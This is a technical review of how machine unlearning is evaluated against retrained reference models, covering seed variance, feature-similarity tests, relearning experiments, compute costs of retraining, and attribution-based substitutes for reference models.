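The weights of retrained models can differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the original model's, which makes comparing weights useless. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and then retrained it without five classes of trees. They repeated the retraining twice with the data in a different order. All of these runs started from the same pretrained weights, so they compared how each run had changed those weights. The relative distance between two retrained models was 0.72 to 0.73, and the distance between the original model and a retrained one was 0.75.

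When training started from scratch, two retrained models were 1.54 to 1.67 apart, and the original was 1.58 away, within that range. Two unrelated lists of weights with the same overall size are about √2, or 1.41, apart, so these networks' weights have almost nothing in common.

In *SUPREME*, a software framework for testing removal methods, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) used six methods to remove whole people from a face classifier. All six unlearned models were nearly the same distance from the reference in weights, between 31.5 and 32.3, but their accuracy on the forgotten faces exceeded the reference's by 0 to 89 percentage points.

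These results suggest checking that any measure meant to detect failed removals places the original model well outside the range of the reference models. If it doesn't, a removal method that does nothing will pass.

Reference models can share the same pretrained weights if the forget set was only in the fine-tuning data, because it did not affect those weights. If the forget set was in the pretraining data, each reference model has to be trained from scratch.

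### The seed of the original model

Unlearned models have an extra source of variation because each inherits the peculiarities of its original model. Many papers train only one original model and run the removal method on it several times. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2026) examines the variation between original models that this misses, using 75 original models trained on CIFAR-100 and another 75 trained on a version that groups the same photographs into 20 broader classes. It runs each removal method ten times on every model, each time with a different unlearning seed, which fixes the method's random choices.

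They then split the variance of each score into two parts. The training part, σ²_train, is the variance between original models after averaging over the runs on each. The unlearning part, σ²_unlearn, is the average variance between runs on the same original model. If a researcher trains I original models and runs the method J times on each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\mathrm{var} = \frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\mathrm{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{unlearn}}}{J}\right).$$

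More runs reduce only the unlearning part, while more original models reduce both.

UNSIR uses artificial noise to damage a model's accuracy on the forgotten class, then repairs the model on retained images. When it removed a whole class, accuracy on that class had a variance of 38.6 squared percentage points between original models and 22.9 between runs on the same original model. Averaging ten runs on one original model gives a variance of 38.6 + 22.9/10 = 40.9, or a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. Averaging one run on each of ten original models gives a variance of (38.6 + 22.9)/10 = 6.15, or a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Even an unlimited number of runs on one original model would leave a standard deviation of 6.2 points.

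A researcher with one original model also could not notice the problem. Ten runs on it typically have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the paper would report a standard error of 1.5, about a quarter of the true uncertainty.

The variances for accuracy on the forgotten images differ greatly between methods:

| Method | Whole class, training part | Whole class, unlearning part | Part of a class, training part | Part of a class, unlearning part |
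|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, corrected code | 455.2 | 0 | 295.1 | 0 |
| UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.2 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| Random Labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 43.4 |

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. It makes no random choices, so earlier papers reported only one run. But when SSD was applied to different original models, their accuracy on a forgotten class afterwards had a standard deviation of about 21 points. This figure may overstate the variation, because Lanyon and colleagues corrected an error in the published code without retuning the method's settings.

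The seed of the original model usually mattered more than the unlearning seed, but there were exceptions. When Random Labels, which fine-tunes on the forgotten images with random labels, removed part of a class, results varied much more between unlearning runs than between original models. When it removed a whole class, accuracy on that class hardly varied. The table averages over several forgotten classes, and the variances differed so much between classes that the UNSIR calculation describes a typical case at best.

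The retrained models generally varied less than the unlearned ones, so a single unlearned model may be unrepresentative even when the retrained models differ little from one another.

Training an original model usually costs much more than running a removal method, so it can make sense to run the method several times on each one. If the two costs are c_train and c_unlearn, the best number of runs per original model is about

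$$J = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{unlearn}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{train}}}\cdot\frac{c_{\mathrm{train}}}{c_{\mathrm{unlearn}}}},$$

rounded up. If the two variances are equal and training costs ten times as much, that means four runs. The number of original models then depends on the precision required. To measure UNSIR's accuracy on a forgotten class to within one point either way, with 95% confidence, a researcher would need an average of 184 original models and three runs on each.

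Lanyon and colleagues also tested a language model with 1 billion parameters on the smallest TOFU forget set, with one removal run on each of five original models. With gradient ascent, both forget quality and general ability varied across nearly the whole possible range. Some of the variation in forget quality may come from the measure, a p-value, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1 even when two models match perfectly. This can't explain the variation in general ability.

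Removal may magnify small differences between original models. Yu and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with four seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and tracked the probability the model assigned to the forgotten material. The confidence intervals were narrow for the first few steps of removal and then steadily widened. If that is typical, methods that change the model more will be harder to evaluate from one seed.

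### When the forget set is small

A small forget set makes the comparison even noisier. In a second experiment, Andreou and colleagues removed a random 0.1% of the training photographs, about 18 images, and repeated the process with ten seeds. Some of their results for accuracy on the forgotten images are below, in percentage points with standard deviations across seeds.

| Classifier | Method | Accuracy | Difference from the reference |
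|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Retraining | 88.3 ± 8.5 | 0 |
| ResNet18 | Fine-tuning on the retain set | 91.1 ± 20.7 | 2.8 ± 24.3 |
| ResNet18 | Random Labels | 39.4 ± 37.5 | −48.9 ± 34.0 |
| Vision transformer | Retraining | 90.0 ± 5.7 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | SSD | 35.0 ± 40.8 | −55.0 ± 38.0 |

Fine-tuning on the retain set nearly matches the reference on average, but its results have a standard deviation of 24 points, so the result from a single seed is often far from the reference. A paper that used one seed could have reported a near-perfect match or a serious failure.

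The variation among reference models comes mostly from the small sample size. If a model has an 88% chance of getting each of 18 images right, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, close to the 8.5 observed. The unlearned models vary much more. But Andreou and colleagues drew a new forget set for each seed, so their figures combine the effects of the initial weights, the data order, the choice of images and the randomness of the removal method.

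When whole people were left out of the training data instead, the ResNet18 references got none of the forgotten faces right with any seed, and their accuracy on everyone else was 97.4 ± 0.1. In that setting, one reference is enough to measure accuracy but not to compare what happens inside the models.

### Ten reference models

Kim and colleagues compared features with only one retrained model. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used ten to test seven other methods. They trained these reference models on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, leaving out the 5,000 aeroplanes. They used an eleventh retrained model to check the test itself.

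They used six measures of similarity, including the CKA alignment from the previous section. For each measure, the 45 possible pairs of reference models give a range of values that ordinary retraining can produce. To allow for the small number of models, Yong and colleagues used bootstrapping: they drew ten models at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, computed the range again, and repeated this 10,000 times. They then counted how often the unlearned model fell outside the range:

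- at least 95% of the time: the test detects a difference from retraining;
- at most 5% of the time: it finds no sign of one;
- anything in between: the result is inconclusive.

The eleventh model showed no sign of a difference on five of the six measures. On the sixth, it was outside the range 18% of the time, which counts as inconclusive. This is reassuring, but one model is too few to establish how often the test would wrongly flag a properly retrained one.

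The test detected a difference for six of the seven methods on all six measures. The seventh, POUR-P, was inconclusive on two measures that use retained images and failed the other four. Several of these models had zero accuracy on aeroplanes, as the references did. For aeroplane images, the CKA between pairs of references ranged from 0.78 to 0.84. SSD's average alignment with the references was 0.60, barely above the original model's 0.58.

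Yong and colleagues also measured the direction in which each model's average features moved away from the original model's. For aeroplanes, the references all moved in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.96 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). For the other nine classes, the similarities were only 0.44 to 0.65, so a method that matched one reference's direction on retained images would partly be matching chance variation. SCRUB and SSD, at −0.28 and −0.34, moved somewhat against the references' direction, which seed variation doesn't explain.

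The range may be too narrow for other settings, because all the models began from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. Yong and colleagues saw similar patterns with larger image collections and other networks, but they had only one reference model for each, so they couldn't apply the decision rule there.

### Are the differences harmless?

Yong and colleagues prove that models' outputs can agree perfectly even when their features differ. Suppose the final layer uses only the sum of two features. Changing an image's features from (2, 5) to (5, 2) leaves the sum at 7, so the output stays the same. Their proof changes the features of every forgotten image in this way, by adding a vector that the final layer ignores.

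Such a change is harmless when people see only the model's outputs, but not when they have the weights, because the added vector marks every forgotten image. So the objection is stronger for a model behind an interface than for one that anyone can download.

To see whether the differences matter in practice, Yong and colleagues ran a relearning test, fine-tuning each model on five aeroplane images until it recognized 90% of unseen aeroplanes. They also froze each model's features and trained a linear probe, a new final layer, on the full dataset. This measures how easily a simple classifier can pick out aeroplanes from the features.

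| Model | CKA with references, aeroplanes | Linear probe accuracy, aeroplanes | Passes needed to relearn | Runs that relearned | Accuracy on other classes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 45% | 44–48 | 7 of 10 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 70% | 25–35 | 3 of 3 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 70% | 15–16 | 2 of 3 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 46% | 4–5 | 3 of 3 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 75% | – | 0 of 3 | – |

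The results for SSD and POUR-D support the view that the differences matter. Models unlearned with either method relearned aeroplanes sooner than any reference model did and kept more of their other abilities, so they had probably retained something useful from the original training. But this evidence comes from only three runs per method.

SCRUB relearned fastest, but it then got every image from the other classes wrong. A model that labels everything "aeroplane" would also pass the 90% threshold, so SCRUB's speed isn't good evidence of surviving knowledge. SCRUB is almost identical to the references on the linear probe, which suggests that the knowledge did not survive.

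Amnesiac is the strongest evidence for the objection. It also relabels the forgotten images, and its features were far less like the references' than those of SSD or SCRUB, yet it never relearned the class within the time allowed. Its high probe score shows that aeroplanes still form a recognizable group in its features. But relabelling may have created that group by giving the images unusual features. The group would then reveal which class was removed without making that class easier to relearn.

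The range between references allows for the harmless variation that retraining produces, but not for harmless side effects that only a removal method produces. A model outside the range therefore differs from a retrained one, but it may or may not retain the knowledge, and finding out requires something like a relearning test. Yong and colleagues also warn that being inside the range does not certify that a model has forgotten.

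The models' outputs also did not fully match. Accuracy on aeroplanes was the same, but a membership inference test gave 26% for the eleventh retrained model, which is the reference, 40% for SCRUB, and only 4% to 5% for Amnesiac and SSD. Yong and colleagues count lower scores as better, but SCRUB's score is well above the reference and the other two are well below it. The results are strong evidence that zero accuracy is a poor test of removal, but weaker evidence that looking inside a model finds failures that a careful comparison of outputs would miss.

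### Hundreds of models for each photograph

Ten models are enough to estimate a rough range for an average score, but a person who asks for one photograph to be deleted needs a test for that photograph. The first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, was designed around such a test. In the 2023 competition, 1,121 teams had to remove the influence of some people's photographs from a model that predicts age from faces. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers scored the entries.

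For each forgotten photograph, they collected the confidence in the correct answer from 512 unlearned models and 512 references. They then looked for the threshold, or pair of thresholds, that best told the two groups apart. Such a rule can call an unlearned model retrained or a retrained model unlearned. If the rates of these two errors are a and b, the estimated distance is

$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-a}{b},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-b}{a}\right\},$$

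where δ is a small fixed allowance. If both error rates are 10% and δ is negligible, ε is log 9, or about 2.2. If both are 50%, the rule is no better than guessing and ε is 0. Each photograph earned points that halved with every additional 0.5 of ε, and the organisers averaged the points and adjusted them for lost accuracy.

This approach can't work with one model on each side, because a threshold can separate any two different numbers. With two models on each side, some threshold separates the groups perfectly a third of the time even if both come from the same distribution. Using hundreds of models makes perfect separation by chance very unlikely and makes it possible to measure low error rates.

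To save computation, the contest applied each entry to a single original model, varying only the unlearning seed. The organisers later repeated the analysis 20 times, each time with 1,024 models of each kind and a new original model for every unlearned one. The single-model design had underrated one entry, Fanchuan, the least random of the methods. This fits what Lanyon and colleagues found for SSD, since a method with little randomness of its own can't reproduce the variety of retrained models from one starting point.

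Reusing the same 1,024 original models and references in all 20 repetitions gave similar scores and the same ranking of methods. So a benchmark may need many reference models, but it doesn't need new ones for every comparison. The organisers also found that methods with similar accuracy gaps could have very different scores.

### Choices that more seeds don't settle

Training reference models with more seeds gives a better estimate of the retraining distribution, but "the same training without F" can still mean different things. Triantafillou and colleagues applied the same learning algorithm to the retain set for the competition, and anyone who trains a reference this way still has several decisions to make.

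Reference models can differ in whether the removed data is replaced. The average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 becomes 5 if the 30 is left out, but 6 if it is replaced with a 10. If a patient withdraws consent, the natural choice is to leave out her records. A company that loses the right to use a collection of books might well have bought another collection instead, so the model it would otherwise have had is one trained on the replacement.

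Replacement keeps the amount of data the same, so the reference model isn't worse merely because it was trained on less data. But the new data may teach some of what F taught, or something that the original model never learned. Many replacements are also possible, and each has its own retraining distribution. A removal method has no access to the replacement data and can't reproduce its effects, so leaving F out is the fairer standard for judging it. Replacement is better for finding out what F contributed compared with the same amount of ordinary data. The choice hardly matters for 18 photographs out of thousands, but it could matter a great deal when F is a tenth of the data.

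If nothing replaces F, the developer must also decide whether to match the original model's number of passes through the data or its number of updates. In the aeroplane experiment, which used batches of 128 images, one pass takes 391 updates with all the data and 352 without the aeroplanes. Fifty passes therefore come to 19,550 updates for the original model but only 17,600 for the reference, so the reference gets less training. To match the number of updates, the reference would have to see each retained image 55 or 56 times instead of 50. That would give it more chances to memorize those images, which could change its score on a membership inference test.

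Yong and colleagues used early stopping, which ends training when the model stops improving on a separate set of images. Without F, the same rule may end training earlier or later than in the original run, so repeating the rule is different from repeating the original run's length.

The same question arises for hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Developers usually choose them by trying several values on the full dataset, so F may have influenced the choice. Suppose F contains thousands of false labels that an attacker added, and the developer responded by choosing settings that stop the model from fitting individual examples closely. A reference trained with those settings is still affected by the attack. Retuning them on the retain set removes that effect, but the reference then differs from the original model in its settings as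 well as its data.

Keeping the settings fixed isolates what F did during training, which is the part a removal method can hope to undo. Retuning gives a better idea of the model the developer would have built. Papers should therefore state which kind of reference they used. Where the choice is debatable, training a few references of each kind would show whether it affects the result. Amnesiac's CKA of 0.09 on aeroplanes, against a range that starts at 0.78, would probably count as a failure whichever way Yong and colleagues had trained their references. POUR-P's 0.915 on retained images, against a range that starts at 0.914, might pass with one kind of reference and fail with the other.

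## What does a reference model cost, and what can stand in for it?

Training several references of each kind is practical for an image classifier but rarely for a language model. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in training is

$$C \approx 6NT,$$

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when training works out how to adjust the parameter.

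Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10²² operations. Leaving out a small forget set hardly reduces this. Training with ten seeds for each of five forget sets produces 50 models and takes about 10²⁴ operations.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in 7,620 chip-hours on A100s. At that speed, 64 chips would take about three weeks to train one of the 7-billion-parameter references and nearly three years to train all 50. References for commercial models would take far more computing. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a single reference for it would take about 7 × 10²³ operations.

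Fine-tuning a reference model takes much less compute than pretraining one. Lanyon and colleagues needed about ten minutes to fine-tune a new 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, so 50 such models would take a little over eight hours. This probably explains why TOFU and MUSE, the benchmarks that include a retrained model, both put the forget set in the fine-tuning data.

### Obstacles that money doesn't remove

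Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data, so nobody else can retrain the model. The developer may not be able to either, if a licence has expired or it has since deleted other people's records.

Even someone who has all the training data must find every copy of F to leave it out. Wei and colleagues had a similar problem when they inserted texts into a corpus, because they had to make sure the texts weren't already there. They searched for long exact matches and removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the corpus. Removing every document that matched a short test question would have discarded too many, so they didn't insert any question that already appeared in the corpus. An exact search misses paraphrases and translations, which would stay in the reference model's training data.

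Some training steps also depend on the original model. For example, the developer may have trained it on people's ratings of its answers. F may have influenced those answers, and reusing the ratings could pass some of that influence to the new model, so a faithful rerun needs new answers and new ratings.

A researcher who can't get around these obstacles needs a substitute, or a test that requires no reference at all.

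### Repeating only part of the training

Repeating only the fine-tuning, as TOFU does, gives a misleading reference if F was also in the pretraining data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on a chemistry handbook, and the pretraining data already included a web copy. Repeating the fine-tuning without the handbook leaves everything the model learned from the web copy, so an unlearned model could match this reference after losing only what the handbook added during fine-tuning.

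Another substitute is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, from before F first appeared. It contains no influence of F, but it also lacks everything the model learned afterwards. The Hubble models show how much that can be, because some were trained on 500 billion tokens and others on only the first 100 billion of those. On MMLU, a four-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.0% after the smaller corpus and 53.9% after the larger. Someone who used a checkpoint from a fifth of the way through training as a reference would attribute to F a difference that came from the other 400 billion tokens. A real checkpoint would probably score even lower, since the shorter run had completed its learning-rate schedule and a checkpoint would be only partway through.

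A better option is to resume training, without F, from a checkpoint saved before F first appeared. This gives the model that the same run would have produced without F, and it avoids repeating the training before the checkpoint. But the saving is large only when the developer introduced F late, and developers usually shuffle pretraining data. If F consists of n documents in random positions, the first one appears on average 1/(n + 1) of the way through training, which is halfway for a single document but only 1% of the way for 99.

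Data from late in training also seems to affect a model most. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models with the inserted texts confined to different parts of the run. A model trained on the texts only in the first quarter did not memorize them, according to the tests used. One trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model trained on them throughout.

### A smaller model

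A developer could instead train a small original model and a small reference, and assume that a large pair would differ in the same way. Training a model with 1 billion parameters takes an eighth of the computation needed to train one with 8 billion parameters on the same data.

A smaller stand-in could underestimate what F added to a larger model. The larger Hubble model memorized more of the inserted text than the smaller one at every number of repetitions, and its memorization became measurable after fewer of them.

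A small reference may also lack knowledge that a larger model would learn from the same retain set. After training on 500 billion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter Hubble model scored 25.7% on MMLU, no better than guessing, while the larger one scored 53.9%. Suppose both models were references and MMLU were the test of whether a removal had worked. A large unlearned model that scored 54% would match the large reference but score 28 points above the small one, which would make the removal look like a failure. A developer who relied on the small reference would then go on to remove knowledge that the model had learned from the retain set.

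### Training in shards

Developers can also plan for deletion before they train. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer adds each shard's data in slices and saves a checkpoint after each one, so retraining can start from the last checkpoint before the record was added.

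After this partial retraining, the system is exactly what sharded training without the record would have produced. SISA therefore provides a true reference only for a system trained in shards, not for a single network that has already learned from all the data.

The saving also shrinks quickly as the forget set grows. With S equal shards and n forgotten documents placed at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

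$$S\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^n\right].$$

With 20 shards, one document means retraining one shard, ten documents mean about eight, and 100 mean nearly all of them.

Each model also learns from less data. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, observe that methods with provable guarantees for neural networks tend to reduce accuracy considerably or require major changes to training. For language models, the drop in accuracy could be severe. Dividing Hubble's 500 billion tokens into five shards would give five models like the one that scored 28.0% on MMLU. A vote among models that score near chance is unlikely to recover the 53.9% scored by a single model trained on all the data.

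### Public pairs of models

Researchers who can't afford to pretrain a reference can download one. The main Hubble release has eight models, covering both sizes and both corpora. Each combination has a "standard" model trained on ordinary web text and a "perturbed" one trained on the same text with insertions, including passages from books, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions. Wei and colleagues chose at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions make up only 0.016% of the larger corpus, and the perturbed models show no loss of general ability.

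The standard model is a reference for removing all the insertions at once, but only an approximation for removing some of them. In their removal experiment, Wei and colleagues used half of the texts that appeared 256 times as the forget set and tried to preserve the other half. A true reference would have trained on the preserved half and learned the format of the biographies and how birthplaces go with nationalities, so it would probably guess the forgotten details better than the standard model does.

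The biographies that appeared zero times allow a partial correction. Because they were chosen at random, the perturbed model's score on them estimates how well a model that has learned the format can guess details that were not in its training data.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether different kinds of insertion affect one another. They trained three 1-billion-parameter models, each with one kind of insertion (copyright, privacy or test questions), and each matched the model trained on all three on its own kind of text. The absence of the book passages therefore shouldn't matter much when the forget set consists of biographies. The check doesn't show whether training on some biographies affects a model's performance on others.

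In the removal experiment, a successful method would match the standard model's performance on the forgotten half and the perturbed model's performance on everything else. None of the three methods did. They all moved the model towards the standard one on the forgotten texts, but also damaged its performance on the similar texts it was supposed to keep. Using those similar texts as the retain set, instead of Wikipedia articles, did not fix this.

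The 256 repetitions make the experiment easier to measure but less realistic. On passages from little-read books, a simple membership inference test on the largest perturbed model had an AUC of 1.0 for passages that appeared 256 times, 0.73 for those that appeared 16 times and 0.54 for those that appeared once, where 0.5 is guessing. A removal method that did nothing could pass this test on a passage that appeared once. The suite also has only one model for each combination of size, corpus and insertions, so it can't show how much references vary with the seed.

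### Predicting what the reference would answer

Sometimes researchers need only the reference model's outputs. Data attribution estimates how each training example affects an output, and these estimates can predict what a retrained model would do. Let f_x(θ) be the original model's output on an input x, and let β_i(x) be the estimated effect of training example i on it. The predicted output of the reference is

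$$h(x) = f_x(\theta) - \sum_{i \in F}\beta_i(x).$$

For a classifier, the output could be the margin by which it favours the correct label. Suppose the margin for a cat photograph is 4. The forget set contains that photograph, which adds 1.5 to the margin, and two similar ones, which add 0.5 and 0.3. The predicted margin without them is 4 − (1.5 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 1.7, so the retrained model should still recognize the cat.

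Georgiev and colleagues use these predictions to guide removal. Gradient ascent increases the model's error on each example to be forgotten. It should stop when the error reaches the level a retrained model would have, but that level is unknown and differs between examples. Their method, datamodel matching, instead predicts the reference model's outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set, then fine-tunes the original model to reproduce them.

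Georgiev and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, comparing the margins of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. The predicted outputs closely matched the real ones for almost all images. The fine-tuned models also came close, but deviated more on a minority of images, especially retained ones. When real reference outputs were used as the targets, fine-tuning took less than 5% of the computation of retraining.

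The drawback is that estimating the effects takes a lot of computation. Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models on random subsets of the data and fitted a regression to their outputs. The same estimates then work for many forget sets, so this may be worthwhile for a small classifier. For the 7-billion-parameter language model, even 1,000 full training runs would take 20 times as much computation as the 50 references they were meant to replace. TRAK, which estimates the effects from gradients, needed about a thousandth of the computation. Its predictions were less accurate, but removal based on them still beat earlier methods. Georgiev and colleagues leave language models to future work.

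In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) do without the thousands of models by working backwards through every step of a single training run. This lets them calculate exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight would change one output. They then assume that removing an example completely has a proportionally larger effect.

The MAGIC paper tested its predictions by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted ranking of the resulting losses with the actual one. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned Gemma language model with 2 billion parameters. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of removed data rose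 to 20%.

For each test question, however, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Predicting answers to the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set would take as much compute as 1,200 to 2,000 training runs, while 50 real reference models could answer any number of questions. MAGIC therefore saves compute only when there are few questions and many possible forget sets. It also predicts the outcome for one fixed seed, so estimating the retraining distribution requires repeating the calculation for other seeds.

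Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share computation between questions. One backward calculation can measure a weighted combination of several questions, so their method, SPELL, measures a few combinations and estimates the individual effects from them. They checked the estimates for 500 test questions against 300 retrained models, and the table gives the average rank correlations.

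| Model | Method | Backward calculations | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned language model | MAGIC | 500 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned language model | SPELL | 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuned language model | SPELL | 50 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

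MAGIC's results for the language model are almost perfect, but the model has only 92 million parameters, and the removed examples came from a fine-tuning set of 2,048 short passages. SPELL outperformed the other low-compute methods when it used at least one backward calculation for every five questions, but its predictions are too weak to replace a reference. Other low-compute methods can be even weaker. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a best score of 0.11 on a fine-tuned model with 14 million parameters, after a wide search for good settings.

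These scores also come from removing random examples, while a real forget set usually concerns one person or subject. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one changes little because the model can learn the fact from the other. Both estimated effects, and therefore their sum, may be near zero, even though removing both documents would remove the fact. Georgiev and colleagues found a related difference between random forget sets and sets of related images. For random sets, they needed only each image's effect on the model's output for that same image. For related images, they also needed each image's effect on the output for the others.

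Predictions also cannot fairly test a removal method that used them as targets, because the method would match them even where they were wrong. *GUDA* (2026) creates a similar risk for image generators. It uses unlearning to approximate retrained models, then uses those approximations to estimate the influence of groups of training images. If they served as references for another unlearning method, a match would show only that two removal methods agree. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) handles this better. It trains a language model to lower an attribution score and compares the result with a real retrained model, acknowledging that true unlearning would be difficult to prove formally.

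### Do small or fine-tuned models predict what happens in pretraining?

Some patterns seem to carry over from small or fine-tuned models to larger pretrained ones. In Hubble models of both sizes, memorization increased with repetition. The damage from removal in the pretrained 8-billion-parameter model was similar to what MUSE found in fine-tuned models. If a method ruins related knowledge in a ten-minute fine-tuning experiment, there is little reason to expect it to be more precise on a larger model.

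Good results are less trustworthy. Fine-tuning puts the forget set at the end of training, where Hubble's inserted texts left the strongest traces and Yu and colleagues usually found forgetting slowest. Wei and colleagues also cite earlier work in which memorization developed differently in fine-tuning and pretraining. Fine-tuning may therefore make the target text harder to remove, but it may also make removal look easier, because the model has had no time to learn other things that depend on that text.

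Small image experiments have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues list eight earlier papers on removal from image classifiers, and the largest dataset in their list has about 110,000 images. They argue that tests this small create a false sense of security, and their comparison of features in models trained on the much larger ImageNet supports this.

The evidence on attribution doesn't cover pretraining either. Like MAGIC's language-model tests, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) retrains from a pretrained model. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data. One way to ensure this is to train the model for a few hundred steps first, but the method then can't estimate the effect of the data used in those steps.

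The Hubble models would allow a more direct test. Researchers could fine-tune the standard model on biographies that the perturbed model saw during pretraining, then apply the same removal methods to both. If the same methods succeeded on both models, the case for relying on fine-tuning benchmarks would be much stronger.

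## Does matching the reference model mean the capability is gone?

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained the original model to copy a reference model's answers, using models small enough to retrain without the target data. No practical removal method is likely to match a reference's behaviour more closely, so the experiment tests whether even a very close match means the capability is gone.

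The original language model had 100 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The Korean text was the forget set, so the reference model trained on the English alone. In a second experiment, models with 300 million parameters trained on English text and arithmetic problems, and the forget set was the multiplication and division problems. The reference model trained on extra English text in place of those problems.

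### A close copy that relearns quickly

Lee and colleagues copied the reference by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model, here the reference, gives to each possible next token. One student started as the original model, and the other started from random weights. Both were trained on English and Korean text until their probabilities almost exactly matched the reference's.

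Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text the original model had seen. They tried ten learning rates on each model and recorded the best result at every point in training, as a determined attacker would. The student that began as the original model regained Korean quickly, while the student that began from random weights took about as long as the reference model. The pattern was the same for arithmetic, and it held at every learning rate in both experiments.

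The second student rules out the possibility that distillation made Korean easier to learn simply by exposing the students to Korean text. Both students saw the same text and the same probabilities, but only one relearned quickly, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

Two models can therefore give almost the same answers while one still holds much of the forgotten capability in its weights. A measure that compares only outputs, such as FADE, would probably have passed both students. Cho and colleagues hypothesized that methods designed around FADE would make knowledge harder to recover. This result counts against their hypothesis, because a perfect method of that kind would produce roughly the matched model.

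As with differences in features, this matters most when people can fine-tune the model, because they can get the capability back with little training. If people can only use the model through an interface, a matched copy may be about as safe as the reference, as long as it also matches the reference on unusual prompts.

### How equal outputs come apart

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove that a single training step can separate two models whose outputs agree. They consider training that updates only the final layer. Let φ(x) be the list of features that the earlier layers compute for an input x, η the learning rate, and g_i the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output on example i. For a model with one output, a step on example i changes the output on another example j by

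$$\Delta f(x_j) = -\eta\, g_i\, \big(\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)\big).$$

Suppose again that the final layer adds up two features. The reference model gives one forgotten image the features (2, 5) and another (5, 2), while the unlearned model gives both (2, 5). Both models output 7 for each image. The dot product of the two images' features is 20 in the reference model and 29 in the unlearned model, so one training step of the final layer on the first image, with η = 0.01 and g = −1, raises the output on the second to 7.20 and 7.29 respectively. The unlearned model represents the two images identically, so everything it learns about one carries over to the other.

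CKA compares tables of these dot products. Dolgova and colleagues show that two models with equal outputs will still have equal outputs after a training step on any example only if their tables are identical before centring. They also found that, in image classifiers, unlearned models whose features differed more from those of the retrained models tended to deviate more from the retrained models after partial relearning.

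The proof doesn't cover training that updates every layer, as Lee and colleagues' relearning test did. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by one of the paper's authors, offers an explanation for that case, which it acknowledges is not a formal argument: most removal methods change the weights very little, so the structure that supported the capability is still there, and further training can reconnect that structure more easily than build it from nothing.

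An unlearned model that matches the reference on one phrasing of a question may not match it on another. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to small language models and trained reference models on the same material without the forget set. They selected unlearned models that came close to the reference on the phrasings used in training, then tested them on new paraphrases. On average, these models gave the forgotten facts a negative log-likelihood 2.82 lower than the level for facts never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher.

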